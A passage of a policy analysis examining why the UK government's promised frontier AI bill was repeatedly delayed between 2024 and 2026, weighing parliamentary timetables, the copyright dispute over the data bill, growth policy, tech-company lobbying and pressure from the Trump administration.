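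Vallance also passed up a good chance to make the case for the bill. Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model in March without the safety document he understood the company had promised at Bletchley. He asked whether this added to the pressure for legal duties. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and described AISI's work with the companies. He did not say that the government planned to make the companies' promises binding, which had been the main purpose of the bill.

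### Regulation at the point of use

By 2026 ministers' standard answer had changed. They now said that existing regulators deal with AI "at the point of use", each in its own field.

Vallance had already put the idea to MPs in February 2025, and Kyle's plan had depended on it too, but both made an exception for frontier models. In written answers in the summer of 2025, Vallance still applied the principle only to the "vast majority" of AI systems. He began one answer, dated 23 June and available on Parallel Parliament, by insisting that "AI is not unregulated in the UK". Over the following months, ministers continued to describe the principle but no longer mentioned the exception.

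On 22 January 2026 a peer asked for a timetable for the promised law on general intelligence and superintelligence. The minister began by citing the government's "proportionate, context-based approach" and its support for existing regulators (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). Four days later, the government began by saying that AISI would identify the risks and that its findings would inform the regulators (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Clement-Jones complained that after eighteen months there was no consultation or draft bill, and asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously (Hansard).

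Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI since September 2025, answered a written question on 23 February 2026 about whether Britain's AI regulation was adequate. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he mentioned regulation at the point of use, AISI, a new offence covering AI tools that generate child abuse images, and a review of how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. He said the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed", but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

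Two days later he appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The uncorrected transcript is *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked which regulators could block an AI system before deployment. Narayan could think of one example, the conditions that data law sets for automated decisions, and said that most other regulators check compliance after release. When she suggested that Britain had no real system of prior approval, he replied that enforcement after release, together with AISI's work with developers before it, was "an appropriate starting position". Kyle had told MPs that nobody could defend roughly this arrangement on television.

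Chakrabarti then asked Narayan whether he saw a gap in the rules. He said yes, and named chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act. The government was already seeking new powers to cover them. So ministers were willing to pass laws that affected American AI companies when they could point to people the technology was harming. That counts against the broadest version of the Washington explanation, that Britain gave up regulating AI to please Trump. It is weaker evidence about the frontier bill, which dealt with harms that had mostly not happened yet.

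Narayan suggested a possible reason for the change of emphasis. He had just returned from an AI summit in India where, he said, governments talked about the harms people were suffering now. He compared this favourably with the "insular, elite conversation" about long-term risk at Bletchley. If other ministers shared this view, they had a reason unrelated to Trump to lose interest in the frontier bill. But Narayan was speaking a year after the consultation failed to appear, and his view alone doesn't show what ministers thought in February 2025.

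Lord Rook, another Labour peer, then said he had heard rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. "Are we attaching ourselves more strongly to the US", he asked, or still working with others on AI safety? Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" and listed other governments he had dealt with, including those of South Korea, India, Australia, France and Norway. That was a partial denial of the rumours, but neither he nor Rook connected Britain's alliances with the missing bill.

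Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, appeared before the Lords committee on 3 March 2026. In her opening statement, recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), she put economic growth first, followed by spreading the benefits of technology around the country, keeping children safe online and improving public services. She did not include binding rules for frontier developers among her priorities. She said her department had launched a consultation on children's online safety the day before, and called it the most comprehensive and ambitious in the world. DSIT was evidently able to consult on rules for an industry that American companies dominate when its ministers wanted to, but it had still not published the frontier AI consultation that the government had promised "shortly" in January 2025.

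## Was the bill already late before Trump's election?

When Americans voted on 5 November 2024, the frontier AI bill had not missed any public deadline. But ministers had not started consulting on it, so it was already too late to consult and introduce the bill by Christmas. An unready bill is therefore a good explanation for the first missed date, but a much weaker one for the delay over the following year.

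### What existed on election day

Officials had been working on the idea since before Labour took office. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government said it had no plans for a law specific to AI. By April policy officials at DSIT had begun drafting one, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed in GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. The work was at an early stage. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported speculation that the law would require companies to submit their large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the safety assessments they had accepted voluntarily. Kyle later proposed much the same thing, so he probably inherited some of the work. Part of the "version" that a source described to the Guardian in February 2025 may have dated from Sunak's time.

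Kyle did not inherit a slot for an AI bill in the legislative programme, and the King's Speech did not give him one. The briefing notes did propose reviving parts of the Conservatives' data reforms, as Clifford Chance pointed out in *Labour's approach to UK digital regulation* (2024). In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) judge that Labour "did not fully commit" to an AI bill in its first session. Kyle had quickly won an extra slot for the cyber-security bill, but it is not publicly known whether he tried to do the same for AI.

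The plan became more definite that summer. At the end of July Kyle discussed the bill with Google, Microsoft and Apple, with the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, also present. According to *Whatever happened to the AI Bill?* (Horten, 2024), the Financial Times reported the meeting and said the government planned to have a bill ready by the end of the year. In August the newspaper reported that Kyle had assured technology companies the bill would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one loaded with unrelated measures. According to Computing's account of the assurance, the bill would do only two things, one of which was to make the voluntary commitments binding.

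Ministers had an end-of-year target for the bill, and they set it while Joe Biden was president. The Financial Times's report of the target is useful evidence because it appeared months before the Guardian's sources said that ministers had originally aimed for Christmas.

By October ministers were struggling to meet their timetable. The consultation that Feryal Clark promised "shortly" on 14 October had not begun three weeks later, when America voted. Even if ministers had launched it that day and allowed only two months for replies, it would have closed in January. Whoever won the election, introducing a bill before Christmas would have meant ignoring the consultation they had promised.

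The Christmas target may have been for a draft rather than a finished bill. A&O Shearman suggested in late 2024 that the government might publish a draft before introducing the bill itself, as an earlier government had done with the Online Safety Bill. Publishing a draft in December, with a consultation, would fit the target. It would also fit Linklaters' report that Kyle said, the day after the American election, that he would table the legislation the next year. If that was the plan, then on 5 November ministers could still just about have met the target, and Trump's victory could have been one of the reasons they missed it.

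Ministers' statements later that month suggest that they had more basic problems. On 21 November Vallance told the Lords that the government would launch an "extensive consultation" as part of the bill. When peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said that the existing approach, "which has been a voluntary one", was the correct one, although Kyle had told a Lords committee sixteen days earlier that companies would be under "a compulsion" to submit their models for testing. Vallance's speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

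Vallance also promised "binding requirements" in the same speech, so he may have meant only that AISI should go on working cooperatively with companies. But testing was the main duty in the bill, and the two ministers' statements left it unclear whether it would be compulsory. Government lawyers can't draft a duty properly until ministers agree on what it is. Vallance was speaking after Trump's victory, which might have made him more cautious, but Kyle was still promising MPs a binding law on 3 December.

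### A department with other things to do

A&O Shearman noted that the government had prioritised two other technology bills, on data and cyber-security, and thought this might simply be because they were "ready to go". The data bill built on one that the Conservatives had failed to pass. The frontier AI bill had only a few months of early drafting behind it and no earlier British law on the subject to adapt. Horten had similarly suggested in the summer that ministers might have realised the bill was complex and overlapped with others they were preparing.

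DSIT was also reorganising. Kyle had brought the government's main digital teams into the department. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had commissioned three reports in his first week. Two were about the state's own technology, and the third was Matt Clifford's plan for the AI industry. He had also negotiated a budget with the Treasury and was preparing for the next spending review.

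Clifford's plan may have held up the consultation directly. It covered some of the same ground as the bill, including the future of AISI, and ministers might reasonably have wanted to publish it first. That would explain why no consultation appeared in the autumn without any reference to America, though Clark already knew the plan was coming when she said "shortly" in October. The ministers' reply to the plan in January 2025 renewed the promise of a consultation.

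The department also had to write a second AI consultation, on copyright. AI companies train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, and rights holders wanted more control over this use and payment for it. In September 2024 Clark told the Labour conference that she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" on the subject. She later said that the government was only holding round tables with the two sides, according to Taylor Wessing (2024). On 21 November Vallance promised a formal copyright consultation "shortly", in the same speech in which he mentioned the frontier one.

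By 29 April 2025 he could tell peers that the copyright consultation had been published, according to Parallel Parliament. DSIT had still not published the frontier one. Copyright was the more bitter subject, and DSIT had to handle it jointly with the culture department, which normally slows work down. If DSIT had too few staff to write both papers at once, that would explain why the frontier paper came second, but not why DSIT never published it.

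### The data bill and the copyright dispute

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was DSIT's main bill of the session. Its subjects included digital identity, the sharing of NHS data and a map of underground pipes and cables. On 3 December 2024, the first day of its committee stage, Kyle complained to MPs that peers had tabled 230 amendments. The table shows the bill's progress alongside what was happening to the frontier AI bill, using the official list of stages in *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025).

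| Data bill | Frontier AI bill |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024: introduced in the Lords | Clark had promised a consultation "shortly" nine days earlier |
| 3–18 December: four days in committee in the Lords | Kyle described the bill to MPs on 3 December; the Christmas target passed |
| 5–12 February 2025: left the Lords and had its first Commons debate | Vallance told MPs on 11 February that there was "no Bill at the moment" |
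| 7 May: passed the Commons, with changes | Vallance had said in late April that a consultation would come later in the year |
| 12 May–11 June: nine exchanges between the two Houses | In June the Guardian reported a plan for a wider bill |
| 19 June: became law | On 2 July Vallance was "looking at the case for legislation" |

Both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill can become law. When they disagree, they send it back and forth, a process known as ping-pong. The data bill went through nine rounds, according to Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary "ping-pong"* (2025), with each House's turn counted as one round. The Lords had five and the Commons four. Ping-pong took up nine of the fifteen days on which either House debated the bill.

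The Lords, led by the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron, wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa joined the campaign for stronger copyright protection. On 3 June the Commons rejected one version of the Lords' amendment by 317 votes to 185, on the ground that it would cost public money, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2025).

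The Lords gave way on 11 June in return for weaker promises. The government had to produce an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the Commons shortened a deadline from twelve months to nine, and Hogan Lovells (2025) confirm that the assessment was due within nine months of the Act. Ministers also had to report on their progress after six months.

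The dispute is a better explanation for why ministers did not introduce the frontier bill in the summer of 2025 than for the earlier delays. Ping-pong began on 12 May, too late to explain why the bill missed Christmas or the delay that the Guardian reported in February.

The copyright clauses had never been part of the government's plan for the data bill. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs described them as "totally new clauses" that the Lords kept adding and the Commons kept removing. The proposal to let companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out belonged to the separate copyright consultation, though Tech Monitor reported that it was in the bill. Peers could attach copyright rules to a bill about AI developers even more easily than to one about data, so the government's business managers had a good reason to keep an AI bill away from the Lords until the dispute was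 over. Ministers don't seem to have said so publicly, but the plan they adopted in June suggests that they saw the connection.

A general shortage of parliamentary time is a weaker explanation. Other bills were certainly waiting. During the dispute, the blog's author asked his MP how long the session would last, and the MP guessed at least eighteen months because the King's Speech programme was "barely a quarter of the way through". But the session lasted into 2026, so ministers still had many months after the data bill became law. Without ping-pong, that bill would have needed six days of debate in the two chambers and another six in committee, and it was far longer than the two-part bill Kyle had described. A short bill can still take up a lot of time if peers add amendments to it, and Kyle had promised the companies that he would avoid this.

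### Kyle's "comprehensive" bill

In June 2025, shortly before the data bill passed, the Guardian reported that Kyle intended to replace the narrow bill with a "comprehensive" one covering AI safety and copyright in the next session of Parliament. The new bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which the newspaper's sources thought could take place in May 2026, according to Tech Monitor. Ministers were therefore delaying the law by about another year. A government source told the Guardian that they could use the new bill to find a solution on copyright, and that work would begin "in earnest once the data bill passes".

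This was a new plan. On 11 February, Vallance had told MPs that the bill would be "limited to frontier AI work", according to the UK Parliament transcript. In late April he described a law on future systems that, as Hersey reported, would exclude anything existing regulators already covered. That description was less of a change than it seemed, because he had said in November 2024 that the law would focus on systems "coming tomorrow". He also still treated copyright as a separate matter with its own consultation. The wider scope was probably only a few weeks old when the Guardian reported it, and it cannot have caused the earlier delays.

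The copyright dispute could have caused the next delay. Nobody had found a settlement that both musicians and AI companies would accept, and the reports that Parliament had just demanded were not due until March 2026. Ministers could hardly legislate on copyright before then, and because Kyle had put safety and copyright in the same bill, the safety measures had to wait too.

But Kyle did not have to put AI safety and copyright in the same bill, since testing models for dangerous abilities has nothing to do with paying songwriters. He could have introduced his two original measures in the autumn of 2025 and left copyright for later, and ten months earlier he had promised the companies a bill without such additions. The wider scope explains why the bill was delayed another year, but it doesn't explain why ministers chose to widen it.

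The dispute over the data bill is the most likely immediate reason. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commons had argued that another AI measure would deal with copyright transparency, which depended on there being such a measure. Kyle also wrote to MPs promising a cross-party parliamentary group on AI and copyright. The prospect of a large AI bill in the next session gave peers a reason to let the data bill pass, and the government did not have to concede anything at the time.

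Adding copyright to the bill would have been an odd way to disguise a delay meant to please Washington, because American AI companies had more to fear from new copyright rules than from a duty to allow tests they already allowed. It would make more sense if the government doubted that the bill would ever appear, which is possible, since promising a bigger bill later is an easy way to drop a smaller one now. Tech Monitor repeated the claim that the government first delayed the bill to align with the United States, but did not give that as the reason for widening it.

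Ministers did little afterwards to show that they were serious about the plan. In July Lewis Silkin (2025) still told clients to expect a comprehensive bill, though not "any time soon". On 21 July Vallance told peers that a "more widespread AI Bill" needed due consideration, according to Hansard. He agreed that the subject was urgent and cited the Online Safety Act, the new data Act and the Crime and Policing Bill as proof, but none of these required companies to submit frontier models for testing.

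### The consultation that never came

A crowded parliamentary timetable cannot explain the missing consultation. Ministers can publish one without using time in Parliament or a slot in the legislative programme. They do not need a draft bill either, because they can describe the problem and ask for views.

On 17 November 2025, more than a year after Clark said the consultation would come "shortly", peers were still asking what it would cover. In the same exchange, the minister promised that a consultation on digital identity, a policy the government had announced only in September, would start "in the coming few weeks" (Hansard), a more specific timetable than Clark's.

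Ministers may have disagreed about the paper, leaving it unready, which could explain such a long silence. The Treasury, the business department or Downing Street could have blocked it without anyone outside the government knowing. They could have disagreed about investment, the companies' objections or how the Trump administration would react.

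## Could growth policy and company lobbying explain the delay?

Growth policy gave ministers a reason to hesitate over the frontier AI bill before Trump returned to office, and technology companies had many chances to lobby for a delay. But the government's main growth plan for AI called for quick rules on frontier models, and no published record shows a company asking ministers to delay the bill. Growth policy and lobbying may have played a part, but they don't easily explain why, early in 2025, ministers stopped promising a spring consultation.

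### The cabinet's enthusiasm for AI

In November 2024 Lord Vallance brought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to a cabinet meeting. Hassabis told ministers that AI could bring economic growth and a more productive state, and Starmer urged them to be optimistic about it. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" from ministers who had just discovered how hard the job was, as Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup*. The Tony Blair Institute had put the promised savings at £37 billion a year, and Kyle later spoke of a £45 billion "jackpot" for the public sector.

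Ministers short of money therefore had a domestic reason to avoid upsetting AI companies, regardless of who was US president. But Case was describing enthusiasm for using AI, which is compatible with wanting AISI to test it first. Dunn also does not report that anyone at the meeting mentioned the bill. On 3 December, Kyle was still promising MPs a binding law.

When Feryal Clark promised a consultation "shortly" in October 2024, three weeks before the American election, she did not name a bill. She also seemed to step back from the commitment to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off 'shortly,' minister says*. If this meant ministers already had doubts, Trump's victory did not cause those doubts. But Clark may just have given a short answer, since Kyle repeated the commitment to the Lords on 5 November.

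### What the Action Plan said about regulation

The UK government published Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. It contained 50 recommendations for growing the industry, most of them about data centres, data, skills and the government's own use of AI. Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation a strength compared with more regulated countries and advised ministers to preserve it.

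Clifford took a different line on frontier models, writing that it was "essential to act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". His main condition was that any regulation should protect the trust and collaboration AISI had built up. Although he was asking for speed, a cautious minister could have read that condition as a warning, because AISI relied on the companies' goodwill, which a legal duty might damage.

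Clifford wanted the existing regulators to take a lighter touch. They already had a "Growth Duty", a legal duty to take account of economic growth, and he wanted departments to tell them to prioritise enabling safe AI innovation. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven growth, including figures such as how long it took to decide on licences. If that failed, he suggested a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could issue trial licences overriding a sector's normal rules.

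Ministers accepted most of this in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), but they would only "request" the reports, and only from regulators with significant AI work. Before the 2025 spending review, each department would ask its regulators what skills they needed and how they intended to "mitigate AI risks and drive growth". DSIT would assess the answers with support from the Treasury, whose role was financial. Bird & Bird's *What is the impact of the new "AI Opportunities Action Plan" on UK AI regulation?* concluded that the regulators' focus had moved from regulating AI to promoting it.

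The same month, ministers replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* cites widespread reports that they pushed him out to send a "pro-growth message". His interim replacement, Doug Gurr, used to run Amazon's British business.

Ministers presented the planned law as good for growth, even though a new legal duty on AI companies looks out of place in that climate. Their reply to Clifford said it would "provide regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth", as well as protect people from the most serious risks. Experts at a University of Oxford meeting had made much the same case. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, a paper by the meeting's organisers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that a clear bill would help growth because developers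 would find predictable rules easier to follow. That is quite plausible for a law based on promises the companies had already made.

So for growth policy to explain the delay, ministers must have changed their minds about what growth required within a few weeks of publishing that reply. They may have, or the Treasury may never have shared DSIT's view of the bill. But growth had been the government's priority since July 2024, and ministers had kept promising the bill all that time, so that priority alone can't explain why they later delayed it.

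### The investment ministers wanted

The sums on offer were large compared with anything the government could spend itself. By September 2024 Amazon Web Services had announced £8 billion of investment in Britain, which was the subject of the information request in DSIT's *Response* (2024). In January 2025 the UK government put private investment in new data centres at more than £25 billion since the previous July. A few months later a DSIT spokesperson told Democracy for Sale that the government had secured £44 billion of AI investment in a year. Microsoft committed another £22 billion in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Advice letter* to Rishi Sunak about a job with the company. Britain and the United States signed their Tech Prosperity Deal the same month.

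These totals overlap and count announced plans, which companies can scale back later. Even so, the June 2025 spending review gave AI only £2 billion of new public money, according to Dunn. Ministers who wanted data centres needed the companies to build them.

Companies announced the first £25 billion of investment while Kyle was publicly promising to regulate some of them, so the prospect of a narrow frontier law evidently did not deter them. A company would also have gained little by moving its data centres abroad, since a duty to submit models before release would presumably have applied anyway. Companies could have put more pressure on the government by threatening to keep new models out of Britain.

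Ministers may still have been nervous. In March 2025 Jackson cited a Microsoft report estimating that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion. The estimate concerned how quickly businesses and public services adopt AI. Kyle's bill would at most have delayed some models for as long as AISI took to test them, and AISI was already testing models under the voluntary commitments.

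### Do rules keep new models out of Britain?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, provides better evidence on this point. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether Britain and the EU got each model at the same time as the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay. The companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% (about 26 models) in Britain.

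The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases in the data to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules for general-purpose models were new and not yet enforceable when the data ended. Figueiredo (2026) highlighted the same contrast in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

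The 7% figure does not measure the effect of a frontier AI law, because Britain did not have one. It also counts minor and major releases equally, and Britain got, without delay, every model that topped a leading index of AI capabilities. The reasons for delaying or withholding releases are uncertain, since a company that is late with a product may prefer to blame a regulator. Rates also varied widely between companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in Britain, roughly twice the overall rate.

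The study shows that companies sometimes hold models back for legal reasons, so a minister who feared this in 2025 was worried about a real risk. The study had not appeared by then, but ministers could have known of individual cases, such as EU users' 71-day wait in 2024 for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, and the researchers attributed the gap between them to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applied to AI. That supports the case for clear rules at least as much as the case for no rules. Euronews reported that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" of delays, which is not the same as advising them not to regulate.

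In October 2026 Smith cited the 7% figure to argue against the government's proposed powers over AI companies, and wrote that regulatory friction was "already delaying" British access. But the researchers found no delays to publicly released models in Britain in the first five months of 2026. They thought American national security policy might now be the bigger obstacle, after export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models.

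### How often companies met ministers

Unlike the growth explanation, the lobbying explanation requires that companies asked for the delay, or at least made their objections known. They certainly had the opportunity. Departments publish lists of ministers' outside meetings, called transparency returns, and several newsrooms have counted the entries.

Stacey and Milmo found in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* (2025) that Kyle met the tech sector nearly 70% more often than his Conservative predecessor, Michelle Donelan. Democracy for Sale counted 161 meetings across the government in Labour's first six months. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) and Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) gave narrower counts. The figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

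| Who met | Period | Meetings | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle and people from or close to big technology companies | Six months | 28 | Stacey and Milmo |
| Ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft | July–December 2024 | 90 | Democracy for Sale |
| Senior officials and the same five companies | July–December 2024 | 47 | Democracy for Sale |
| Ministers and two technology lobby groups | July–December 2024 | 24 | Democracy for Sale |
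| DSIT officials and Google | October–December 2024 | At least 8 | UKTN |
| Kyle and seven American technology companies | January–March 2025 | 15 | Tech.eu |

Kyle did not dispute the count of 28. Kyle, in *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, jokingly pleaded guilty and said he would not apologise for meeting technology companies, because "that is the job". (He also said it came to about twice a week. It was about once.)

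A minister planning to regulate a handful of companies has to talk to them, whether he means to press ahead or give way. The number of meetings is therefore weak evidence of why the bill was late. The content of the discussions would be better evidence, but the returns contain only a line on each meeting.

Some of those lines mention regulation. On 14 August 2024 Kyle and Clark held a round table on AI regulation, according to the UK government. Google, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services attended. So did the competition and communications regulators, the universities of Oxford and Southampton, and research groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. OpenAI was not on the list. On 25 October Kyle met Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia to discuss the "regulatory environment" and "investment opportunities". Three days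 later he met the Ada Lovelace Institute to discuss AI safety and regulation, according to the government. The companies had far more meetings than their critics, but ministers heard from both.

The timing of events in January 2025 does not fit the lobbying explanation well. Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon between 6 and 8 January, the week before the Action Plan came out, to discuss the plan's objectives, according to DSIT (2025). If any of them argued against the frontier law, they did not immediately persuade the government, which promised on 13 January to consult on the law by the spring.

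### Access and influence

The best-documented link between a frontier company and the bill is a meeting with Kyle on 24 July 2024. Hassabis, who heads a company that the law would cover, agreed to act as an industry "sense check" on the government's work on "AI opportunities, legislation and safety", according to documents that Democracy for Sale obtained. This gave him a standing invitation to comment on the bill, but the site does not report what he said about it, or that he wanted it delayed. Within about a week, the Financial Times was reporting that ministers planned to have the bill ready by the end of the year, so his early involvement coincided with a firmer timetable.

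In September 2024 the head of Amazon Web Services asked Kyle and Rachel Reeves about the CMA, which was then running two investigations involving Amazon. Kyle called himself the "sector's champion" and said he "would advocate" for the company. Later that month the CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon's stake in Anthropic but continued the one into cloud computing. Democracy for Sale reports the offer and both decisions but cites nothing that connects them. The exchange does show that a company could raise a regulatory problem with two cabinet ministers and get a sympathetic answer. Ministers might have responded similarly to an objection to the frontier AI bill.

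Companies probably influenced what the bill would contain, since Kyle had reassured them that it would stay narrow. But a company that has won a mild bill has less reason to lobby for a delay. And if companies had been deciding his timetable, it would be strange that he planned in June 2025 to add copyright to the law.

The records may omit the meetings that mattered. Varun Chandra, an adviser to Starmer, met the bosses of big American technology companies 16 times without the government disclosing it, according to The Guardian's *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*. The newspaper needed four freedom of information requests over a year to find this out. The Cabinet Office rejected the newspaper's request for all of Chandra's outside meetings as "vexatious".

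DSIT also withheld some of its own papers when it answered a request in June 2025 about several of Kyle's meetings from the summer of 2024, including the round table on AI regulation. DSIT's *Response* (2025) justifies withholding some of this material on the grounds that AI policy was still in development and that companies and officials needed a "safe space" to discuss it. It also cites possible damage to Britain's relations with other countries. The meetings took place before Trump's election, and the request covered other subjects and companies too, so the reference to foreign relations does not show that Washington influenced the bill. Without the withheld papers, nobody can rule out that a company privately asked for a delay, but the withholding is not evidence that one did.

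### What the companies said about binding rules

The main developers seem to have said very little in public in 2024 and 2025 about Kyle's plan for compulsory testing. Their statements on other rules show that they did not all want the same thing.

OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A licence would have been a much heavier burden than Kyle's testing duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025 and said it had "long advocated for thoughtful AI regulation", according to CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI*. Meta was more hostile. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the Sunak government's focus on safety, saying "You're putting people off AI". That was before Labour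 took office, but Kyle met Clegg soon after becoming technology secretary.

OpenAI openly lobbied the British government about copyright in 2025. Its *Response to UK copyright consultation* praised the American approach and urged Britain to avoid "policy uncertainty" or risk giving up its influence over AI. OpenAI might well have said the same about frontier regulation, though promising a bill for years without producing one also creates policy uncertainty.

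OpenAI and the UK government chose to cooperate on safety testing without legal obligations. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, from July 2025, proposed sharing more technical information with AISI and was "voluntary, not legally binding". The memorandum doesn't show who wanted the delay, because it suited both OpenAI, which preferred voluntary commitments, and the government, which needed access to models and had no bill to compel it.

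### OpenAI's call for rules in 2026

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress for mandatory AI safety rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for national regulation based on what models can do and promised to support state laws in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the proposals included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. These proposals went well beyond what Kyle had planned.

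OpenAI made the argument in Britain the following month. Its representatives and Anthropic's urged lawmakers at a session in Parliament to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which cites Wired. The report does not specify which rules they wanted.

This weakens the lobbying explanation for 2025 only slightly. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, presented the policy as a response to "a new chapter in AI capabilities", so by his own account conditions had changed. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the policy as a reversal, so OpenAI may have opposed binding rules the year before. Large developers can also come to support regulation once they have the staff to comply with it and their smaller rivals do not.

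The call is more relevant to the later delay. In October 2026 two of the three best-known frontier developers were asking Parliament for regulation, but in December the government still had no frontier AI bill. Pressure from those two companies is very unlikely to be the reason. Google, Meta or Microsoft may have lobbied against regulation, or ministers may have had their own reasons.

### Why Trump is hard to separate from the companies

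The growth policy and lobbying explanations overlap with the Washington explanation because most of the companies are American. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A minister afraid of losing the companies' investment and a minister afraid of Trump would both delay the bill, talk about innovation and settle for voluntary agreements.

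The companies had also moved closer to Trump. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, according to Democracy for Sale. If big technology companies were by then "inseparable from Trump", as the columnist at Computing put it, an American company unhappy with the bill could complain to Kyle or ask the White House to complain for it. Ministers might have anticipated a White House complaint even if the company did neither.

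The source who linked the delay to Trump also spoke of Britain's attractiveness to AI companies, which is consistent with both motives playing a part. Ministers had wanted AI investment since July 2024 but had still planned to legislate. Trump's repeal of American AI rules could have helped cause the delay by making them think the bill would drive away more investment, even if his administration had no interest in British law.

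## Was Britain moving towards Washington or away from Brussels?

Britain drew closer to the Trump administration on AI during 2025, and ministers had good reason to expect it to dislike the frontier AI bill. But no published record shows an American official objecting to the bill itself. Ministers also wanted to differ from the European Union, but they had wanted that before Trump returned, and a narrow testing law would have been a good way to do it.

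### What changed in Washington

Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government, which was close to what Kyle wanted Britain to require of them. After the order was revoked, a British testing duty would have been stricter than any federal rule American developers faced at home.

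The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up as AISI's American counterpart, also had an uncertain future. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) raised the possibility that Washington would scale it back, and argued that Britain and the EU could then take the lead on AI safety. So a British minister could have seen Trump's return as a reason to press ahead with the bill. Washington kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

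On 11 February Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (GZERO Media, 2025). The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* (2025) reported that he wanted to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's discussions. Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance did not mention the British bill, but he complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies (B360, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*, 2025). A compulsory test for American models would fit that description.

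The White House soon threatened to retaliate against any foreign tax, regulation or policy that hurt American technology companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*. The threat came on 21 February, three days before the Guardian's story about the bill. Vallance had stopped giving MPs a date for the consultation ten days before the threat, so it can't have caused that change. But from late February ministers had a published reason to expect trouble over the bill, even if no one in Washington mentioned the bill to them.

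An American official who disliked the bill would probably have complained in private. In 2026 the House of Commons forced the government to publish the messages that Peter Mandelson, ambassador to Washington for most of 2025, had exchanged with ministers and senior officials. According to the UK government's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026), the search left out diplomatic telegrams and briefing notes. Officials also blacked out passages that could harm international relations, and Mandelson declined to hand over information from his personal phone. An American complaint would most likely be in this missing material, so finding no mention of the bill in the published papers would prove little.

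### The refusal to sign in Paris

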